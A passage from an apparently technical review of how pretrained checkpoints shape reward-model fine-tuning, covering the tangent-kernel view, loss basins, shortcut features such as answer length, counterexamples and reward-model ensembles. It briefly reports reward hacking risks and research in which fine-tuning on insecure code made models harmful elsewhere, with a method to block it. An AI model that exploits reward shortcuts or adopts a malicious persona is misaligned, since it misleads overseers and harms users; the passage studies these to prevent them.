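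A common starting point isn't enough for this result. When Neyshabur and colleagues trained two models from identical random weights, the barrier was only slightly smaller. Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, notes that such models tend to have a low-loss line between them if they also see the data in the same order early in training. Pretraining may play the same role as that early phase, by determining which basin the models reach before their runs separate.

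Part of the barrier between models trained from scratch comes from the order of their neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Two networks can therefore compute similar things with their neurons in different orders, and a straight line between their weights mixes unrelated neurons. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint inherit the same order.

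Chijiwa used this symmetry to transfer training from one checkpoint to another, by reordering the weight changes from a finished run to match the second checkpoint and adding them to its weights. When the first checkpoint generalised badly and the second generalised better, the resulting model inherited the better generalisation. The same weight changes can therefore have different effects outside the training data, depending on the weights they are added to.

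### The linear approximation

If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, calculus gives a simple formula for the result. Let θ₀ be the weights at the start of fine-tuning and θ the weights at the end. The score of an answer x is then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, the rate at which the score of x changes as that weight changes. The gradient doesn't depend on θ, so the approximate model is linear in θ. The starting weights determine its features, which are the entries of the gradient.

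For a preference pair with chosen answer c and rejected answer r, let p be the probability that the model assigns to the judge's choice. The gradient of the loss, −log p, is

−(1 − p)[∇f(c; θ₀) − ∇f(r; θ₀)].

A step of gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, so it adds a positive multiple of the difference in brackets. However many steps training takes, the total movement is a weighted sum of such differences, one for each pair:

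θ − θ₀ = Σ aᵢ[∇f(cᵢ; θ₀) − ∇f(rᵢ; θ₀)].

Putting this into the first formula gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σ aᵢ[k(x, cᵢ) − k(x, rᵢ)],

where k(x, y) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(y; θ₀) is called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a step that raises the score of y also raises the score of x. An answer gains points if it is more similar, by this measure, to the chosen answers than to the rejected ones. The preferences determine the numbers aᵢ, but the starting weights determine what counts as similar.

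If the gradient for x is at right angles to all the training differences, every term in the sum is zero and x keeps its starting score. There are many such directions. If the approximation held, the 82,000 pairs used to train *Nemotron-Cascade*'s reward model could move its 72 billion weights in at most 82,000 independent directions.

Real training departs from this in two small ways. Most developers use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the movement is no longer an exact sum of gradients. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) derives a replacement kernel for early training with Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, also changes weights that have no gradient. In fine-tuning, 37,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 and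 a decay of 0.01 shrink such a weight by less than 1%.

### An example with quality and tone

Suppose that the checkpoint represents two properties of an answer, its quality and the warmth of its tone, and that training changes only the head:

score = w_q × quality + w_t × tone.

In every training pair, the chosen answer is one unit better in quality than the rejected one and has the same tone. The gradient for w_q is −(1 − p), so each step raises w_q. The gradient for w_t is zero because the tones cancel. Two runs start with w_q = 0, but their random heads give them tone weights of +0.3 and −0.3. With a learning rate of 1, the first three steps raise w_q to 0.50, 0.88 and 1.17 in both runs. Suppose training stops when w_q reaches 2. Both runs then give a probability of 0.88 to the judge's choice in every pair, including new pairs of the same kind, but their tone weights are still +0.3 and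 −0.3.

| Answer | Quality feature | Tone feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, neutral tone | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Good, warm tone | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Good, curt tone | 1 | −1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Reads well but cites an invented source, neutral tone | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The two runs agree about quality but disagree about tone, and no held-out pair from the same data source would reveal the disagreement. Both also give full marks to the answer with the invented source, because its two features are the same as those of the honest answer in the first row. No choice of head weights could separate these two answers. Averaging the runs removes the effect of tone but does not fix this mistake. A different checkpoint might represent whether a source is real, but the preference data would also have to include pairs that differ in this respect for the reward model to learn to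 use it.

Starting both heads at zero would remove the disagreement, since both tone weights would stay at zero. But the scores would be no more accurate about the invented source, and the disagreement over warm and curt answers is a useful warning that the preferences contained no information about tone.

Most reward-model training also changes the body of the network, which lets a small random difference in the head grow and spread into the features. The gradient for a weight in the body depends on how that weight affects each feature, multiplied by the head's weight on that feature. In run 1, the head's tone weight starts at +0.3, so raising the tone feature of a chosen answer raises its score, and training changes the body to make the feature rise with quality. In run 2, the tone weight starts at −0.3, so training makes the feature fall with quality. The chosen and rejected answers now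 differ in the tone feature, so the tone weights begin to move too, up in run 1 and down in run 2.

If the head starts at zero, the body's gradient is zero at the first step. By the second step, the head has a weight only on quality, so both runs change the body in the same way, apart from any effect of data order.

The size of the new output weights also affects how much a model uses what it learned in pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work this out for a very simple network, in which each input feature passes through one hidden weight and one output weight. Many settings of such a network can fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. They prove that training finds the one with the lowest total cost, where giving a feature a small weight z costs about z²/(2s). If the layers start pretraining with weights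 of equal size,

s = 2(c + √(c² + β²)) + γ²,

where β is the weight that the feature had after pretraining, c measures the size of the weights before pretraining, and γ is the size of the new output weights.

Suppose c = 0.01, and compare a feature that pretraining used (β = 1) with one that it didn't (β = 0). If γ = 0.1, s is 2.03 for the used feature and 0.05 for the other, so the penalty on the used feature is about 1/40 as large. If γ = 3, s is 11.0 and 9.0, and the penalty is only 18% smaller. A large new output layer makes the result depend less on pretraining. Anguita and colleagues describe a trade-off between depending on pretraining and learning new features, which smaller initial weights in the earlier layers reduce. They found that the same settings mattered in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

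### How close language models come to the linear case

Theorists call training lazy when the linear approximation holds and rich when the network's features change as it learns. The approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that practical networks often operate far from that limit. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually changes them less than training from scratch does, so it is more likely to be lazy.

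Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, which has BERT's design but longer pretraining. They used 16 or 64 training examples per label and repeated each test on five samples of the data. They required the linear approximation to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the tangent kernel to stay roughly the same. They also checked that a model using only the starting kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Eight tasks passed consistently, including several on review sentiment.

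The five tasks that consistently failed include MNLI, which McCoy and colleagues used for their 100 runs. With 64 examples per label, fine-tuning by ordinary gradient descent reached 68.7% on MNLI, while the kernel model reached only 60.4%. The linear approximation therefore missed a good part of what fine-tuning did on this task, even with very little data.

The successes also depended on using the pretrained output layer. To classify a film review, for example, Malladi and colleagues could add "It was" and a blank to the text and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". On some tasks, the kernel model came within 3 points of fine-tuning when such a prompt was used, but fell up to 16 points short without one. Their theorem assumes that a wide enough model already does the task almost perfectly before fine-tuning, and they note that no model with a random output layer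 can meet this condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a reward model with a new scalar head.

Malladi and colleagues connect their results to earlier work by Aghajanyan and others on intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in weight space that fine-tuning needs. Fine-tuning can do nearly as well when weight changes are restricted to a small subspace. The kernel view offers an explanation, because a random projection into a large enough subspace roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and therefore the kernel. This explanation applies only where fine-tuning is already close to linear. Fine-tuning may need only a few directions even if the score doesn't change linearly along them.

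Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, and measured the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation. The table shows some of their results for the sentiment of film reviews.

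| Strength of the penalty | Distance moved | Gap from the linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 cut the distance models moved from their checkpoint by 87% but the gap by only 17%, and weaker penalties made the gap larger. These results modestly support the paper's title. The paper's theoretical claim is more limited, that a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint keeps fine-tuning near the linear case. The accuracies do show that models can stay much closer to their checkpoint than they do in ordinary fine-tuning and still perform about as well on the task.

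Evidence from larger models is more favourable to the linear account. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned four language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to judge the sentiment of financial news. They computed an approximate tangent kernel on 100 examples at the start and after each of ten passes through the data. When they trained all the weights, the kernel's overall size changed but its pattern hardly did, with a cosine similarity to its starting value that never fell below 0.985. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies feature directions that the model already has. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable from a pretrained start if the network is wide enough.

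Under Wang and colleagues' theorem, a similarity of 0.985 still allows an error at each step of up to 18% of the largest step that the kernel permits. Unlike CKA, their measure doesn't subtract averages first. If the gradients for all 100 examples share a large component, the similarity can stay near 1 while the smaller differences between examples change a good deal. A reward model depends on just those differences, since the shared component cancels when it compares two answers. The models in this test also kept their pretrained output layers.

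### Several basins from one BERT checkpoint

Neyshabur and colleagues' result suggested that all models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up in the same basin. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found sets of fine-tuned language models that did not all share a basin, including McCoy and colleagues' 100 MNLI runs.

For each pair of runs, they measured the MNLI loss at points along the line between them. The height of a barrier is the most the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends. Their measure, the convexity gap, is the height of the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Grouping the runs by this measure put 12 of the 100 in a separate cluster. Barriers were low between runs in the same cluster and tended to be high between runs in different clusters.

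| | Larger cluster (88 runs) | Smaller cluster (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on HANS where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The runs in the smaller cluster behaved as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster took some account of grammar, but this made them more likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis that was a complete grammatical unit of the premise. Juneja and colleagues call these different generalisation strategies. The smaller cluster also scored half a point lower on MNLI itself, so the clusters differed slightly in quality as well as in how they generalised.

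The basins explain only part of the run error. Based on the means and standard deviations that Juneja and colleagues report, cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy on those HANS examples, and the rest is variation within clusters. Two runs in the same basin can therefore still differ a lot on inputs unlike the training data, as the quality and tone example would suggest.

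Juneja and colleagues again found two clusters when they trained 100 models to recognise paraphrased questions. As training continued, some runs near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those near the middle of either cluster settled more firmly there. Longer training wouldn't have moved most of the runs out of the worse cluster. Among 48 models trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the only one outside the main cluster generalised best. Those 48 runs seem to have started with the same output layer, so the order of the data may be enough to make a run end up outside the main cluster.

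Two solutions with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curve. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that a curved path can connect fine-tuned language models better than a straight one. Juneja and colleagues also found curves of nearly constant MNLI loss between their two clusters, but models along these curves did badly on HANS. A region of low loss can therefore contain many models that generalise worse than the ones training produces.

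The number of basins also depends on the checkpoint. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa did better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT models. Juneja and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining may explain the difference. But they compared only two checkpoints, which also differed in their training objective and settings.

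### How fine-tuning distorts features

In the linear account, runs from one checkpoint share a mistake when the checkpoint lacks a feature they need. Fine-tuning can also produce shared mistakes when the checkpoint has the right features. Juneja and colleagues summarize 2022 work by Kumar and colleagues as showing that fine-tuning distorts a network by rescaling its existing features instead of learning new ones. Anguita and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that fine-tuning the whole network can do better than training only the output layer on in-distribution data, but worse out of distribution.

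A network with three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the body adds essay quality and code quality, each with a weight of 1, and the head multiplies the total by v, which starts at 0.1. The right score is the quality of the answer, whether it is an essay or code, so the ideal solution is v = 1 with the body unchanged. Suppose we then fine-tune all three weights on essays only, with squared error as the loss.

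The training error is zero when the head v times the essay weight equals 1. Gradient descent raises both, and with small steps it keeps the difference between their squares constant, so v stops at 0.79 and the essay weight at 1.27. Essays now get the right score. The code weight has had no gradient and is still 1, so code gets only 79% of the correct score. The head was fitted to the larger essay feature and is too small for the unchanged code feature.

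Starting the head at −0.1 gives the same result, and starting it at zero gives 79% again. All the runs would therefore give code the same wrong scores, although a head trained on the frozen checkpoint would get them right. An experiment that varied only the fine-tuning seed couldn't distinguish this mistake from one caused by a missing feature.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the head alone until it fits, then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the head reaches 1 in the first stage, which leaves no error for the second stage to correct. The method also limits the influence of the random starting head. Training a linear head on frozen features has no separate local minima, so all runs begin the second stage from much the same place.

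Juneja and colleagues tried this on MNLI with BERT. The barriers between runs became much lower and the strong clusters disappeared, apart from a slight outlier, while accuracy on HANS changed little. They point out that averaging the runs helps less because they are more alike.

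## How pretrained features decide which shortcut is learned, from 2020

In the quality and tone example, the two answers in a training pair never differed in tone, so nothing in training pushed the model to give tone any weight. In real preference data, better answers are often also longer or more confident, and a reward model can fit the labels by scoring any of these features. When two features predict the labels equally well, the data can't determine how much weight each should get. The checkpoint then strongly influences those weights, because gradient descent gives more weight to the feature that the checkpoint represents more strongly.

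### Length and quality in two checkpoints

Suppose the preferred answer in every training pair is one unit higher in quality and one unit longer. Checkpoint A encodes quality at scale 1 and length at scale 2, so an extra unit of length moves its length feature by 2. Checkpoint B has these scales reversed. Training changes only the head, which starts at zero.

Each training step adds a positive multiple of the difference between the two answers' features to the weights. For A, that difference is always (1, 2), so the weights on quality and length stay in that proportion however long training lasts. For B, they stay in the proportion (2, 1). The table uses weights of exactly (1, 2) for A and (2, 1) for B.

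| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference in every training pair | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Points per unit of quality | 1 | 4 |
| Points per unit of length | 4 | 1 |
| Score difference for an answer one unit worse but three units longer | −1 + 12 = +11 | −4 + 3 = −1 |

A feature's scale affects the score twice, once when training sets the weight and again when the weight multiplies the feature, so doubling the scale quadruples the points the feature contributes. Both reward models give a probability of 0.993 to the judge's choice in every training pair, and they would do equally well on held-out pairs of the same kind. But A's model scores the worse answer 11 points higher.

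Changing the fine-tuning seed would not help. Data order has no effect because all the pairs are alike. If the head starts with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and training continues to the same score difference of 5, the figures in the last row change by less than half a point. All the runs from A, and none from B, prefer the worse answer.

B's model also uses the shortcut, since it would prefer a worse answer that was more than four units longer. If length deserves no points, the models' average of 2.5 points per unit is common error, and each model's 1.5-point difference from that average, above it for A and below it for B, is checkpoint error. Averaging the two models also gives the wrong result, with the worse answer 5 points ahead, although the disagreement between the models would at least be a warning.

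The result is the same if training adjusts the two scales as well as the head. Quality and length receive the same push at every step, and with small steps their points stay in a ratio of exactly 1 to 4 for A.

### Adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better

The obvious remedy is to add counterexamples, training pairs in which the shortcut favors the wrong answer. Suppose the preferred answer in some pairs is one unit better but one unit shorter. If these pairs make up half the data, their effect on the length weight cancels that of the ordinary pairs from the first training step onward, and only quality raises the score.

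A smaller share of counterexamples also works, but slowly. With 10% counterexamples, the early steps from A still mostly reward length. As the model fits the ordinary pairs, the factor (1 − p) shrinks their influence, and the counterexamples count for more. With a learning rate of 0.1 and each step averaging over all the pairs, A's model needs about 90 steps to rank every training pair correctly, and about 600 to stop preferring an answer that is one unit worse and three units longer. In between, it would have perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, including counterexamples, and still prefer the worse answer. With 1% counterexamples, it takes about 50,000 steps to lose that preference. B's model ranks the two answers correctly throughout.

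The tangent kernel explains the gap. For A, the dot product between an ordinary pair and a counterexample is 1 − 4 = −3, so each training step on an ordinary pair makes the model worse on the counterexamples. For B, the dot product is 4 − 1 = +3, so the same step makes the model better on them.

With very long training, the starting scale stops mattering. The points for quality keep growing, but the points for length settle at half the natural logarithm of the ratio of ordinary pairs to counterexamples. When that ratio is 9 to 1, both checkpoints settle at about 1.1 points per unit of length. Reward models seldom train that long. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade*, for example, made one pass through its data.

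### Measuring how easily a feature can be extracted

Features in a real network have no known scale, so researchers measure extractability, which is how easily further training can read a feature from a model's representation. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) started from a puzzle in McCoy and colleagues' results. Classifiers trained on BERT's representations can recover who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy, yet the 100 fine-tuned runs averaged 19% accuracy on sentences that swap subject and object. About 10% of the MNLI training examples with overlapping words also contradicted the shortcut, because their label was not entailment.

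Their measure is minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send a list of labels to somebody who already has the inputs. They split the labels into blocks, starting with 0.1% of the data and growing from there. A classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one, and each label costs

−log₂(probability the classifier gave to the correct label).

Encoding a label takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.014 bits if the model gives it 0.99. A feature that the model learns from a few examples therefore has a shorter description than one that takes hundreds. The target is the feature that determines the label, and its relative extractability is the MDL of the shortcut divided by the MDL of the target. If this ratio is above 1, the target is easier to learn than the shortcut.

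Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of target and shortcut features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" creates a counterexample, which has the shortcut but is ungrammatical. They began with 2,000 sentences that each had both features or neither. They raised the share of counterexamples from zero to 50% in steps and recorded the lowest share at which a model became almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99).

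The table gives rank correlations between relative extractability and two outcomes. The second column of figures comes from Lovering and colleagues' later summary of the work.

| Model | Correlation with the share of counterexamples needed | Correlation with average F-score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors only | −0.58 | 0.14 |

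The easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models often learned the right rule with no counterexamples. The relationship is strong for BERT and moderate for GPT-2, whose correlation of −0.50 accounts for a quarter of the variance in ranks. For BERT, the ratio also predicted better than the MDL of the shortcut alone (−0.71) or of the target alone (0.44), so the outcome depends on how easy each feature is to extract relative to the other.

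Lovering and colleagues point out that these correlations don't establish a cause. The measure is also less independent of the outcome than it sounds, because they computed it by training the whole network on the same kinds of sentence that they used in the main experiment. A feature that is learned quickly in one fine-tuning run is likely to be learned quickly in another. The measure does show that how quickly the model learns each feature on its own predicts which one it relies on when both are available.

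T5 needed more counterexamples than BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Lovering and colleagues suspect this was because they gave it a linear output layer in place of the text output it was pretrained with. Reward models also have a linear layer in place of their pretrained output, so they may need more counterexamples than a model that keeps its pretrained output.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had a target feature and in a negative tone if it didn't. A separately trained sentiment model supplied the reward. When the target was easiest to extract, GPT-2 ignored the shortcut even without counterexamples. For three harder targets, it needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and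 50%.

The 50% case was only a partial success. GPT-2's reward also fell sharply on prompts that had both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. They also left out runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature. The result still matters for reward hacking because, if a reward model and the language model it trains come from related checkpoints, the same easy feature could be favored both in how the reward model scores answers and in what the language model learns from those scores.

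### How much pretraining it takes to favour the better feature

A checkpoint can represent a feature well and still favour a simpler one. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning Which Features Matter* by comparing RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text. They pretrained three models each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion.

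The tests paired four linguistic features with five surface features. For example, one linguistic feature was whether the main verb ends in "ing", which requires finding the main verb, and one surface feature was whether the sentence contains "the". The two features always agreed in the training sentences and always disagreed in the test sentences, so a model's answers showed which feature it had used. The test sentences also came from different templates. Control tasks, with only one feature to learn, checked whether each model represented that feature.

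Most models, even those with little pretraining, passed nearly all the controls, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words handled two grammatical features poorly. But when a surface feature was also available, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used it instead of the grammatical one. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples.

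| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never completed the change, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway there with none |

In one task, a model could classify sentences by whether they had an irregular past-tense verb or by whether they were in title case. RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples in 10,000 to use the verbs, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. In the terms of the two-checkpoint example, more pretraining seems to raise the scale of linguistic features relative to surface ones, long after the model has learned to represent the linguistic features. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) similarly reports that pretraining a model to fill in missing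 words makes it rely less on misleading individual words than training it from scratch does.

Sentence length was one of the surface features, but most of the models used the linguistic feature instead, even when the training data contained no counterexamples. The models relied on capitalisation much more often than on length. These results are a reason not to take the two-checkpoint example too literally. Whether a checkpoint represents length strongly has to be measured, and the sentences in this test were far shorter than typical chatbot answers. Reward models do often overrate long answers, but that bias could come from the labels as well as the checkpoint.

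### When the size of a pretrained feature matters less

We can calculate how much of the checkpoint's preference survives fine-tuning in the simple network of Anguita and colleagues. Each feature in that network has a number s, which grows with its weight β after pretraining. If two features always agree in the fine-tuning data, minimising the training objective divides the total weight between them in proportion to s.

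Suppose one feature has a pretrained weight of 1 and another has a weight of 4, and the network's weights were close to zero before pretraining (c = 0.01). When the new output layer starts small (γ = 0.1), the values of s are 2.03 and 8.03, so the stronger feature gets about four times the weight of the other. When the output layer starts large (γ = 3), the values are 11.0 and 17.0, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. A developer could therefore weaken the checkpoint's influence by starting with a larger output layer, without changing the checkpoint or the preference data, but this would weaken the checkpoint's preference for good features just as much.

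Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes. In one, the penalty on using a feature is inversely proportional to its pretrained weight. In two others, pretraining has almost no effect; one favours solutions that use few features, and the other spreads weight widely. The fourth reuses pretrained features to some extent and also somewhat favours using only a few of them. They prove that no setting can do both fully.

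They looked for the intermediate regime in ResNet-18, an image classifier. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard image collection and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. With the settings their theory favours, the last layer used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, but those that remained were still aligned with the pretrained ones. This would be expected if fine-tuning selects from the checkpoint's features. The theory covers only networks whose features don't interact, and the experiments did not control how much the old and new tasks overlapped.

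Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyze the same competition using the tangent kernel. The kernel's values for every pair of training examples form a matrix K, whose eigenvectors are patterns of scores across the training set. When the loss is squared error and the kernel stays fixed, the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue is learned ten times as fast.

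For a linear network they also work out the final weights. Suppose the data form clusters at right angles to one another, each containing a share π of the examples, with its centre at distance m from the origin and the same variance σ² in every direction. The weight for a cluster's direction has size

πm / (σ² + πm²).

Suppose m = 1, a shortcut cluster has 95% of the data, and a cluster of counterexamples has 5%. If the variance is 1, their weights are 0.49 and 0.05, and the shortcut dominates. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. So a shortcut can keep its advantage even after training has converged, but only if the examples in each cluster vary enough. Unlike in the two-checkpoint example, a larger scale isn't always an advantage here, because moving a cluster further out makes its direction quicker to learn but can reduce its final weight.

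Their experiments are closer to fine-tuning, because they started from a pretrained ResNet-18 with its new output weights at zero. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when 95% of the birds in the training pictures appeared against the matching background. They measured a feature's availability, defined as

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where g lists the labels that the feature would assign. Availability is high when those labels line up with the patterns that the network learns fastest. The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels, both for the birds and for a task about hair colour. Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at what the trained network predicted on test images. The result therefore shows that the learned shortcut fits the kernel better than the true labels do, but they did not predict the shortcut in advance.

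### Results from networks trained from scratch

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple features before complex ones. Researchers have studied it mostly in networks that start from random weights, where the architecture and the input determine which features are easy to learn. These networks have no pretraining, so the results support the argument about pretrained checkpoints only by analogy.

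Before turning to language models, Lovering and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, a counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough for perfect results. When the target was whether the first and last numbers match, the network kept failing even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen that found the same pattern with images. If two features were equally predictive, networks usually came to represent the one that a linear classifier could most easily read before training began. They sometimes relied on a less predictive feature because its relation to the label was linear.

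LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a strong version of this for a two-layer network. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on whether the first two entries match, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is a shortcut that nearly always equals the label. Training first increases the weight on the shortcut exponentially fast. Once the network fits most of the examples, the gradients shrink, and the network makes little progress on the real rule.

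By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the counterexamples. By then, the network has seen roughly enough data to have learned the real rule if there had been no shortcut. The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but keeps the shortcut too. Similarly, in the two-checkpoint example, counterexamples limit the points for length but don't remove them.

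Counterexamples are hard to collect when nobody knows what the shortcut is. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes an alternative for language modelling, which is to train a small model briefly, use how the loss on each example changes to separate easy examples from hard ones, and repeat the hard ones more often in the main training. Examples whose loss falls early probably contain an easy feature, so repeating the others gives the harder features more weight. For reward models, this risks giving more weight to labelling errors too, since a pair can also be hard because the annotator chose the wrong answer.

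### What fine-tuning reuses and how to block it

A checkpoint's features include some that its pretraining task never needed. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, trained image networks on pictures of two digits side by side, with labels only for the left digit. They then froze each network and trained a new output layer to read the right digit. The new layer's accuracy rose with the correlation between the two digits in the pretraining data. Even with no correlation, it did better than the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had kept some information about the right digit.

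When Mohamud and Brink set the weights on the right half of the picture to zero before pretraining, small disturbances during training still let some information through. With handwritten digits on both sides, a fully connected network reached about 49% accuracy on the digit it had never needed to read. If leftover features depend partly on random starting weights and data order, two pretraining seeds could give a reward model different features to use as shortcuts. Mohamud and Brink did not compare seeds this way, and their networks were tiny compared with language models.

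Fine-tuning the whole network can also change which features are available. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examined image models fine-tuned on data with shortcuts. It found that the earlier layers contributed most to encoding the shortcut, while the later layers were mainly responsible for losing the feature that should have determined the label. Keeping feature layers trained on data without shortcuts made the models more robust, since the final layers then had to use the right features.

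Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, tried to stop language models that write text from relying on an unwanted feature during fine-tuning, without deleting it from the checkpoint. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make its answers harmful on unrelated subjects. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain this as a shortcut, in which the model learns the character of a malicious author along with the coding task because all the examples fit such an author. In the earlier research, the same insecure code did not have this effect when it was presented as teaching material.

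Their method first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way with LoRA. For each weight matrix, it finds the single strongest direction of change, which a pair of unit vectors u and v describes. It then discards that run and fine-tunes again from the checkpoint, replacing each gradient g by

g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

The method removes the part of the gradient that would push the weights in the suspect direction again, but leaves whatever the checkpoint already had in that direction. On a 32-billion-parameter coding model, it removed all the measured harmful behaviour and kept 98% of the coding-task performance of ordinary fine-tuning. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it cut the harmful behaviour about fivefold. A third model, trained on financial advice from right-leaning forum posts, drifted less than half as far to the right on unrelated political topics.

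These results are better evidence of cause than a correlation between extractability and behaviour, because the data and the checkpoint stayed the same and only the permitted direction of learning changed. The method depends on the unwanted feature producing one strong, consistent direction while the real task spreads over many. The two-checkpoint example does not meet that condition, because every pair pushes A's weights along (1, 2). Removing the strongest direction would remove quality along with length, and the reward model would learn nothing from the pairs. It would still need some pairs in which the better response is not the longer one.

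## Reward models with the same and with different pretraining seeds, 2022 to 2025

The experiments on shortcuts used classifiers and text-generating language models. Researchers have studied the checkpoint's influence on reward models mostly through ensembles, groups of models whose scores a developer can average or check for disagreement.

### An ensemble from one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wanted to use disagreement between reward models to choose which pairs of answers people should label. Human comparisons are expensive, and this method, called active learning, limits labeling to the pairs that would improve the reward model most. Disagreement could also make RLHF safer if the language model avoided answers with uncertain scores, but they tested only active learning.

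The experiments used language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained on C4. Each ensemble member started as a copy of one pretrained model with a new, randomly initialized head, and fine-tuning updated the whole network. Each member also trained on its own random half of the preference data, so members differed in their data as well as their fine-tuning seed.

The data were human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one where the members' predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other ways of choosing comparisons did no better.

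Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's disagreement was related to its error. To get comparisons with known answers, they trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from it. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for ensembles of three and 0.36 for ensembles of 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

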